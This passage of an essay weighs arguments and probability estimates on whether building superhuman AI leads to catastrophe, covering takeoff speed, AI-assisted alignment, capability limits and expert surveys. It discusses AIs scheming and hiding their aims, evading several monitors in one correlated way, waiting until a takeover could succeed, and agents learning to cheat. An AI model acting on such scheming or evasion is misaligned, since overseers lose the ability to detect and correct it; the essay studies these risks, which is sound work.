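A reply on MIRI's side conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The reply's author dated passable Go programs to 2009, about eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs comparable to human players existed in the mid-1960s and took around 40 years to become seriously superhuman. The same progress in recognising dogs took about five years, from 2012 to 2017.

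The same author defended a narrower version of the claim. Suppose a job requires someone to spot dogs with an error rate below 10%, and skilled people manage 5%. The best program of 2012 couldn't do that job, but by 2014 or 2015 a program could, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than any person and could run without rest.

This defence changes what "outstrips" means. The 2015 program was better value than a person but was not much better at recognising dogs. Still, speed and cost matter a great deal, as MIRI's imagined nation of fast scientists illustrates.

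The Go and chess figures also depend on the starting point chosen. Go programs took years to get through the amateur range and about one year to get through the professional range. The period that matters for the single-chance premise runs from AI that can help with alignment research to AI that can take over. Board games suggest that this period could be short but give little idea how short, since an AI can't practise running a laboratory or a government millions of times.

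### What a few years would change

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last weeks or months, and a slow one would last years. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, argued in the discussion that MIRI's essay implicitly assumes a fast takeoff, and that its argument is missing important steps if takeoff is slow.

Shlegeris expects the danger to be much more obvious if AIs about as good as people at software, research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence does. People could also study those AIs to learn when serious misalignment arises, and use them for alignment research and to guard against stronger systems. The early AIs might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them.

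When someone from MIRI's side asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, Shlegeris answered that it made AI takeover look about a third as likely. He puts the overall chance of takeover at around 35%.

Greenblatt estimated the chance of one way things could go well. He put about 60% on AIs not scheming (hiding their real aims) in the vast majority of situations until somewhat after they outperform top human experts at nearly everything. He put about 35% on a scenario in which this holds and people also have a decent amount of time with AIs at that level and successfully hand alignment work over to them. These figures imply that, if the AIs aren't scheming, the rest of the scenario has about a 58% chance (0.35 ÷ 0.60). He added that things could also go well in some worlds outside this scenario. His 35% is a separate estimate from Shlegeris's 35% for takeover, which appears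 in the same discussion.

A contributor to MIRI's essay replied that people who hope to use such a window are too confident about what it will look like. The contributor listed many ways humanity might be saved, such as a breakthrough in reading AIs' internal workings, or AIs that are slightly kind. Each has some chance, but the contributor expected them to fail together, so a long list adds little. This is a fair warning against adding up hopes as if they were independent. The objection about overconfidence applies equally to an argument for near-certain doom, which also needs a confident view of those years.

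### Yudkowsky's dragons

Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff doesn't solve the problem. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. The citizens can learn from the baby dragon, but what they learn has to carry over correctly to the adult, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Raising a hundred dragons at slightly different speeds doesn't help either, because when the city first faces dragons that could destroy it, it will have practised only on dragons too weak to do so.

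Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from this step, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was making the stronger claim that it will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To know whether a change of conditions is dangerous, we need to know what changes and why it should matter.

Shlegeris thinks it matters how far apart two levels of ability are, the level at which AIs begin to plot against people and the level at which they could win. If plotting begins far below the winning level, researchers can catch weak AIs doing it and test remedies on them. If it begins only when AIs are already far better than people at everything, then for a while people will have very capable helpers that aren't plotting. The worst case is that AIs reach both levels at the same time, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. Individual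 humans, for example, are clever enough to plot against one another but not to overpower humanity.

One commenter objected that if plotting begins in very weak AIs, a remedy that works on them still has to work on much stronger ones. Yudkowsky answered with an invented example in which 24 things change between the period when failures are visible and the period when they are fatal. Researchers notice early signs of 12 changes, imagine another six in advance and reproduce them on purpose, and don't foresee the last six. In his example, everyone dies if a third of the researchers' solutions fail under those six changes, even though the other two-thirds still work.

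Whether everyone dies depends on how the solutions fit together. Take five safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and suppose that they fail independently. If safety requires all five, it holds with probability

(2/3)^5 ≈ 13%.

If any one of them is enough, because each can detect a rebellion in time for people to stop it, the probability is

1 − (1/3)^5 ≈ 99.6%.

A commenter made this point, arguing that good safeguards should overlap so that two-thirds of them would be plenty. But safeguards against an intelligent opponent are unlikely to fail independently, because an AI that understands how its makers watch it may get past all five monitors in the same way. Overlapping safeguards therefore protect much better against accidental faults than against an AI trying to get around them.

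Shlegeris also doubted that two dozen things would change at once if progress were gradual, since machine learning doesn't usually advance in such jumps. Yudkowsky asked whether he expected AI to pass individual humans, humanity as a whole and the takeover threshold at comfortable intervals, with only one thing going wrong at a time. Shlegeris said he didn't, but he thought that if thoughtful researchers had reduced cheating step by step as models improved, their methods would probably still work after one more tenfold increase in effective computing power. He expected real companies to be far more reckless than that.

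Yudkowsky is right that a slow takeoff still ends in a first critical try, but he hasn't shown that the try will fail. Shlegeris is right to ask what changes at that point. If AIs are secretly working against their makers, the most important change is that they can now win, and their good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of how they will act then. If they aren't, there is no special reason for their behaviour to collapse just when a takeover becomes possible. So most of the uncertainty about the first critical try is about whether training produces AIs with hidden aims.

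### Handing the problem to AI

Greenblatt's scenario relies on AI to do much of the alignment research. He illustrated it with AIs that are nearly perfectly aligned with what their company wants and somewhat better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. Very roughly, he supposed that a company could run enough copies to get three million years of labour per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed, and that it spent a fifth of this on the safety of future models. In two months, safety research would get

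3,000,000 × 0.2 × (2/12) = 100,000 years of labour.

At 50 times human speed, the company would get in two months roughly the work that 10,000 top experts would do in eight years. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be enough unless takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard. He notes that the company could run few experiments, because it would have little computing power for each year of labour, but theoretical work wouldn't need much.

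The contributor to MIRI's essay replied that assuming the AIs are aligned at the start takes for granted what has to be shown. The contributor also expected safety research never to catch up, because better AI speeds up research on making AI more capable at least as much as it speeds up safety work. In Greenblatt's example, capability research gets four times as much labour as safety research.

Yudkowsky raises a related objection on MIRI's website. He thinks that if an AI's plan is good enough to save the world and people couldn't have thought of it, they couldn't foresee all its effects either, so they couldn't check it. That is too strong as a general rule, because checking a proof is often easier than finding it. But few results in alignment research are as clear as a proof, and an AI could produce a plausible theory with a flaw that no human notices.

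Greenblatt's plan makes the problem easier in one respect. People would only have to align an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and they could test it many times because its mistakes probably wouldn't kill everyone. Aligning its successors would still involve a first critical try, but people would have far more expert help preparing for it.

### How fast AI is speeding up

All these hopes depend on how much time there is, and the best recent evidence on that comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which studied internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about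 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

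In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said the feedback loop Good described could start once AIs match the best human researchers.

Doubled speed isn't a fast takeoff by itself, but continued acceleration could shorten the window a great deal. Imagine that going from human-level researchers to an AI able to take over would need six years of progress at the old pace. At a steady double speed it would take three years, the length of window that Shlegeris discussed. If the speed doubled again after every two years' worth of progress, it would take

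2/2 + 2/4 + 2/8 = 1.75 years.

The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

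Only three months earlier, the member of the group who expected such a researcher soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. These findings are compatible, since AI can be behind schedule and still be accelerating faster than expected. But forecasts that move this much after one report on one company should have wide margins of error, as Scott Alexander's do on Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance that less than two years will separate human-level AI from an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives 50% for less than ten years and 75% for less than fifty.

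METR measured well-defined tasks, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI for alignment work. Greenblatt observed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research suits AIs because they can often check results and improve them step by step. It is much harder to check whether a system that doesn't exist yet will be aligned. So AI may speed up the work that brings the threshold closer more than it speeds up the work needed to cross it safely.

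Some people who reject Yudkowsky's level of confidence now share his urgency. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano said in November that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Stopping short of the threshold

Developers could avoid the first critical try by never building an AI capable enough to take over. On MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that one careful developer can't save the world this way. The chips that train AI are everywhere and methods keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, about five others will be able to as well. A weak AI can be safe, but it won't stop a less careful company from building a dangerous one six months later.

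Yudkowsky thinks the leader would therefore need an AI that could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a "pivotal" use. His example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he doesn't recommend but uses to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks any AI that could do something on that scale would itself be dangerous.

This argument is about developers acting alone, but governments have options that a single company lacks. In a later essay, MIRI calls for a worldwide ban with controls on the necessary hardware. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", meaning that governments know where advanced AI work takes place and can shut it down. Yudkowsky had written that restraint by the powerful only gains time unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. But that time is valuable if people use it to solve alignment.

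In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a less drastic plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At one in four, its perplexity is 4, so a lower number is better.

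Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model a more capable agent without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system. This kind of training has also taught some agents to cheat.

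Better measures may be hard to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can disagree even about models that already exist. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

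A limit has to allow for such errors. If ability doubles every six months and the true takeover threshold is a quarter of what developers believe, they will reach it two doublings, or one year, earlier than they expect. A limit set well below the estimated threshold would protect them, but they would also give up more benefits, and each company would have more reason to break the agreement.

Even an accurate measure of capability would leave a gap in the evidence, because a company would have to show that its safeguards worked on a system below the limit before building one above it. Raising the limit in small steps would make that evidence more relevant, since each new system would closely resemble one already tested, and regulators could stop raising it as soon as a safeguard failed. But they couldn't rely on seeing a failure if the AI was waiting for a limit high enough to let it win.

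## How the premises combine into a probability

The five premises of the conditional claim can produce almost any total. Suppose each has the same chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. At 99% each, the chance that all five are true is

0.99^5 ≈ 95%.

If the five premises are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all five are true is 59%. At 55% each, it is only 5%. Someone can therefore think every premise more likely than not and still expect things to go well. But it would be a mistake to multiply the five figures without asking how the premises are connected. If each is 55% likely and one underlying fact makes all five true or all five false, the probability that all five are true is 55%.

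### Carlsmith's multiplication

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's 2021 report, which estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiplies them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, strategically aware AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
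| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

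The two figures of 40% lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects a perfectly aligned agent to be very hard to build, but he is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also thinks that testing will reveal many faults unless an AI actively deceives its makers, which he regards as a fairly specific behaviour. On the fifth premise, he sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the defeat of humanity.

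The 5% includes the chance that nobody can build such agents by 2070, which the conditional claim leaves out. Dividing by the first premise gives the figure on the assumption that they become feasible:

0.051 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 8%.

Assuming strong incentives as well raises the probability to about 10% (0.051 ÷ 0.52). Neither figure is quite Carlsmith's probability for the conditional claim, because the agents he describes need not be superintelligent. He says his numbers would be higher if he assumed sufficiently advanced systems.

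In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he still gave the first premise 65%, his estimate assuming that premise is true would be above 15%. Raising only the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, could account for the whole revision, since it would bring the total to 10.3%.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and asks readers to hold them very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also doubts the whole exercise because the story feels to him like one very specific way the future could go, and because most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it. Rohin Shah still reached a similar estimate. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% from the same premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures, then moved to about 4%.

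### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think this method would give a low answer for almost anything. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Multiplying gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By the time Trump had cleared four hurdles, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

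Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to imagine how different the race would look once Trump had won the early stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to win the remaining two. Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when a surprise is only hypothetical. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

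Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which Carlsmith answered point by point. If people tend to give each stage a probability of about 50%, multiplying n stages gives about 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Soares finds it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures.

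Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises. The premises are that such agents become feasible (65%), that alignment is much harder than building something attractive but misaligned (35%), and that the misaligned agents cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. The agreement is only a weak check, because Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent.

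Soares's estimates are a better test of whether using more premises lowers the answer. For the three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that using six premises would lower his answer. His quick estimates for those were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The extra premises lowered his answer by eight percentage points even though he was watching for this effect. But he and Carlsmith differ by about 70 points, so the number of premises explains little of the gap.

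Most of Soares's hope lies in the first premise, that AI may take longer than he expects. Without it, his other two figures give

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%,

while Carlsmith's give 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%. Both calculations have two stages, so here the difference comes entirely from how hard the two men think alignment is and what they expect to happen if it fails.

It can't be a mistake simply to multiply stages. For any three events,

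P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The mistake is to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Yudkowsky's post also criticised Jeff Kaufman's long list of estimates about cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone well. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he describes Yudkowsky's three errors as a way to get a predictive model wrong, not as errors that every model with stages contains. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters used stages all the time.

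In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Someone who judges a long story of catastrophe or survival as a whole, rather than stage by stage, may therefore find it too plausible.

### If survival needs many things to go right

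Soares's more important objection is that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps. Carlsmith did restate each premise in hopeful terms, but in that version humanity is safe if any one of the hopeful statements is true, so giving each a moderate probability pushes the chance of survival towards 100%.

Soares illustrates the alternative with a list on which survival by 2070 needs three things together: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%), and a research culture that takes it seriously and is competent (60%). These are not his own estimates. They are what a reader who wanted to seem reasonably uncertain might say, and they give

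0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%.

A reader could easily accept moderate numbers on both lists and so conclude that catastrophe has a 5% chance and survival a 22.5% chance. These should add up to 100% but add up to only 27.5%, so at least one list must be wrong, though the reader can't tell which from the arithmetic.

Carlsmith's answer was that survival might not need all three things. Humanity could survive even if AI arrived within 20 years, and a research community of middling competence might solve an easy version of the problem. If there is a 40% chance of surviving without the full set, the chance of survival rises to

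0.225 + (0.775 × 0.40) ≈ 54%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares gave his own, much longer list of conditions for survival. The leading developer needs enough time, which probably requires a lead of several years or caution from all its rivals. Researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, and nobody can leak the technology in the meantime. Because survival depends on so many conditions, Soares thinks catastrophe is the default, and he puts its chance within our lifetimes above 90%.

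Soares raises the objection that he has committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he agrees that his conditions are connected. A world able to meet one of them is probably better at meeting the others, so adding conditions can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be. But he has a low opinion of their competence. His main evidence is the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes in his comments on Carlsmith as a $10 trillion warning that still won't lead the world to ban risky research on viruses.

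Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage than the pandemic. In his report, he credits nuclear accidents with helping to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but expects that an AI capable of that much harm could also kill everyone. The historical record is too mixed to make an incompetent response nearly certain.

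Soares's list also omits a premise it relies on, that an early rogue AI would win, as the commenter titotal objected. People could fail to align an AI and still survive because it lost.

Carlsmith thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate steps it needs, and that a good formulation shows those steps without adding more. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Where a hidden factor connects several steps, he would make it a premise and estimate it directly. In the Trump case, that factor might be whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

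For AI, his candidates for such a factor include a fast takeoff, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". But he sees no strong link between how hard alignment is and either when AI arrives or how well people respond. If listing premises had badly distorted his answer, most of the danger would have to come from scenarios that the premises miss, and he doubts that it does.

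This is a better rule than a general preference for few stages or many. It also allows for cases in which a single premise is easy to satisfy. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering because it has many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. With three independent advantages, each 60% likely to be decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is

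1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%.

A forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, warns that lists of this kind can mislead in the opposite direction. If somebody names ten independent ways an AI could defeat humanity and gives each a seemingly modest 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds comes to 65%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the combined chance should be less than 10%. People find it as hard to give an estimate of 1% as one of 99%, even when it is correct.

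### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for danger to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four stories in which humanity survives because one of these premises is false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
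- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals.

Cappelen and his co-authors treat these as four layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They estimate how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those probabilities. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and consider a period of a few thousand years.

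The paper uses several imaginary characters, and the table below shows how likely each character thinks each layer is to succeed. Only the last two layers, alignment and oversight, matter for the conditional claim, because a plateau means that nobody builds the machine. The final column therefore multiplies only the chances that these two layers fail.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed if powerful AI exists |
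|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

Even the pessimist gives the conditional claim only an 81% probability. To put it above 90%, someone would have to give alignment and oversight each less than about a 5% chance of working, since 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

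Cappelen and colleagues conclude more modestly that the overall danger is probably at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that some plateau saves humanity, alignment and oversight together must work in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%. They consider the strong optimist's numbers unjustified because each survival story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for instance, has to hold even though every country and company would gain by breaking it.

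They also say that their method shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics now have to explain how humanity will survive. Sceptics can use it to see which assumptions they rely on. But in this calculation, as in Carlsmith's, catastrophe requires several things to all go wrong, so each additional way to survive lowers its probability. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance of coming true would cut the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to about 3%.

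A critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses nearly the same method and gets a much lower number. The reviewer gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training produces good enough goals. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods will, then a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the technology down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity. The chance that all five fail is

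0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The probability of catastrophe is 2.9% if somebody builds the machine. The reviewer still considers this an appalling risk, and points out that even a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages would give only a 59% chance of catastrophe.

The reviewer says that each figure assumes the earlier ways out have failed. This is the correct procedure, but it is hard to follow. If ordinary training has failed to produce good goals, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer thought, so better methods are less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 30% raises the total probability of catastrophe from 2.6% to 6%. An AI that has defeated those methods may also be good at avoiding the visible near misses that would prompt a shutdown. If the chance of a shutdown is also lowered, from 60% to 30%, the total reaches 10.6%.

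An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose humanity has four safeguards, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world each safeguard independently fails 20% of the time, and in a careless one 80% of the time. Seen separately, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these figures gives the moderate optimist's 6.25%. The correct answer is

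(0.5 × 0.2^4) + (0.5 × 0.8^4) ≈ 21%.

Each failure is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next safeguard more likely to fail. The first fails with probability 50%, but if it does, the second fails with probability 68%, then the third with 76% and the fourth with 79%. These connections between the stages more than triple the probability that all four fail. Catastrophe is still far from certain, because there is a 50% chance that the world is careful.

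### Many systems, one risk each

So far the calculations have treated the danger as something humanity faces once. Companies will probably build many powerful AI systems, and a small risk from each could add up. If each of 100 systems has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all 100 systems are safe or unsafe for the same reason, such as a training method that works either for all of them or for none, they amount to a single trial and the total stays at 2%. In an intermediate case, there is a 10% chance that the shared method is flawed, and each system built with a flawed method has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per system is still 2%, but if the method is flawed, a catastrophe somewhere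 among the 100 is practically certain, so the total is about 10%.

Cappelen and colleagues use this reasoning against the hope that oversight will protect people for thousands of years. Every form of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a person watching a screen or a switch that has to work, so small risks build up unless they are perfectly correlated. AI might help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to advance unevenly, with new abilities sometimes getting ahead of existing protections. They also expect developers who have a safe system to go on to build a more powerful one.

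The argument that repeated attempts make catastrophe near-certain requires the risk from each new system to stay high enough over enough attempts. If the first system carries a 2% risk and each new one carries half the risk of the last, the total never exceeds 4%, however many systems people build. The attempts could also end, for example if governments enforced a ban or an aligned AI prevented anyone from building a dangerous system.

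Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, makes a stronger claim. SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that less intelligent agents "can’t permanently control more intelligent agents", because no design exists that would allow it. Business Insider reports that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9% and thinks control would require a "perpetual safety machine". In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he compares this safety machine to a perpetual motion machine and puts the chance of building the safety machine close to zero.

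This argument depends largely on the word "permanently". If the chance of losing control is 2% every year and never falls, people will almost certainly lose it eventually, but the cumulative chance takes about 34 years to reach 50%. "Control will fail some day" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the first superintelligence will kill everyone". If Yampolskiy is right that safe control is impossible in principle, the risk never falls to zero, but we can't infer from that how high it is in any given decade.

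Losing control of an AI also wouldn't necessarily lead to disaster. In the passage SciTechDaily quotes, Yampolskiy himself describes a choice between staying in charge and becoming "like babies, taken care of but not in control". An AI that wanted people to flourish could look after them even if they couldn't control it. To conclude that losing control leads to catastrophe, Yampolskiy also needs the premise about wrong goals.

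The repeated-trials argument is most useful as a correction to optimism. If the first few powerful systems are harmless, that may only mean each carries a modest risk. The argument gives the conditional claim little support, because that claim is about what happens when anyone builds even one such system.

### Averaging over models

A person can find an argument for 99% convincing and still not be 99% sure of its conclusion, because the argument itself may be mistaken. Suppose someone gives 60% credence to a model of AI on which catastrophe is 99% likely, and 40% to a different one on which it is 10% likely. Their overall probability should be

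(0.60 × 0.99) + (0.40 × 0.10) ≈ 63%.

This person thinks the pessimists are probably right, yet is far from certain of catastrophe. To reach 90% overall, they would need about 90% credence in the pessimistic model:

(0.90 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

Reaching a 95% probability of catastrophe requires a little over 95% confidence that the pessimistic model is right. Raising the model's own estimate cannot replace that confidence, since changing it from 99% to 100% would raise the total in the first example by less than one percentage point.

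Carlsmith suggested a version of this test to Soares. He noted that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think catastrophe is very likely if advanced AI arrives by 2070, and asked how likely they are to be right. Treating their whole picture as a single premise avoids the multiple-stage fallacy and keeps the connections between its parts. Carlsmith thinks there is some chance that thinking of AI systems as roughly rational agents is "misguided somehow". Soares also allows that his model may be "way off-base for some reason", and says this is one of his few remaining sources of hope.

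The answer also depends on the alternative model. If the second model in the example gave a 70% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, the average would be 87%. A defender of the conditional claim could therefore argue that the situation is bad on any reasonable view, even if the details of MIRI's account are wrong. That argument would need separate support, since the reasons for expecting 99% come from the account in doubt.

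Averaging also raises very low estimates. Someone whose preferred model says 5%, but who gives 20% credence to the model that says 99%, should put the overall chance at

(0.80 × 0.05) + (0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 24%.

To keep the total below 6%, they would have to be about 99% sure that the pessimists are wrong.

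## Expert estimates and the case for staying uncertain

How much we should trust MIRI's account depends partly on what other informed people think of the danger. Most of them give far lower probabilities than MIRI's "upward of 90%". But survey respondents usually estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all, without being told to assume that somebody builds a superhuman system. Their answers therefore can't be compared directly with the claim that catastrophe is near-certain if somebody does.

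### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is from late 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A gap like this appears when a minority gives much higher answers than the rest. For example, if eight people out of ten say 5% and the other two say 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%.

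Unlike that question, another one in the same survey assumed superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The other 62% gave less than 10%. This is the closest any large survey comes to testing opinion on whether building such an AI would make catastrophe near-certain. The match is imperfect because respondents could imagine an AI built decades from now with much safer methods than today's.

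The answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The two medians can't both be right, since the broader question covers every case the narrower one does. Different people answered the two questions, but the mention of losing control probably made that possibility more vivid.

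AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, but only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the results would be skewed towards worry. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate how robust it is.

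A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" without mentioning extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article on the survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey shows that extinction isn't most researchers' top worry about AI. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

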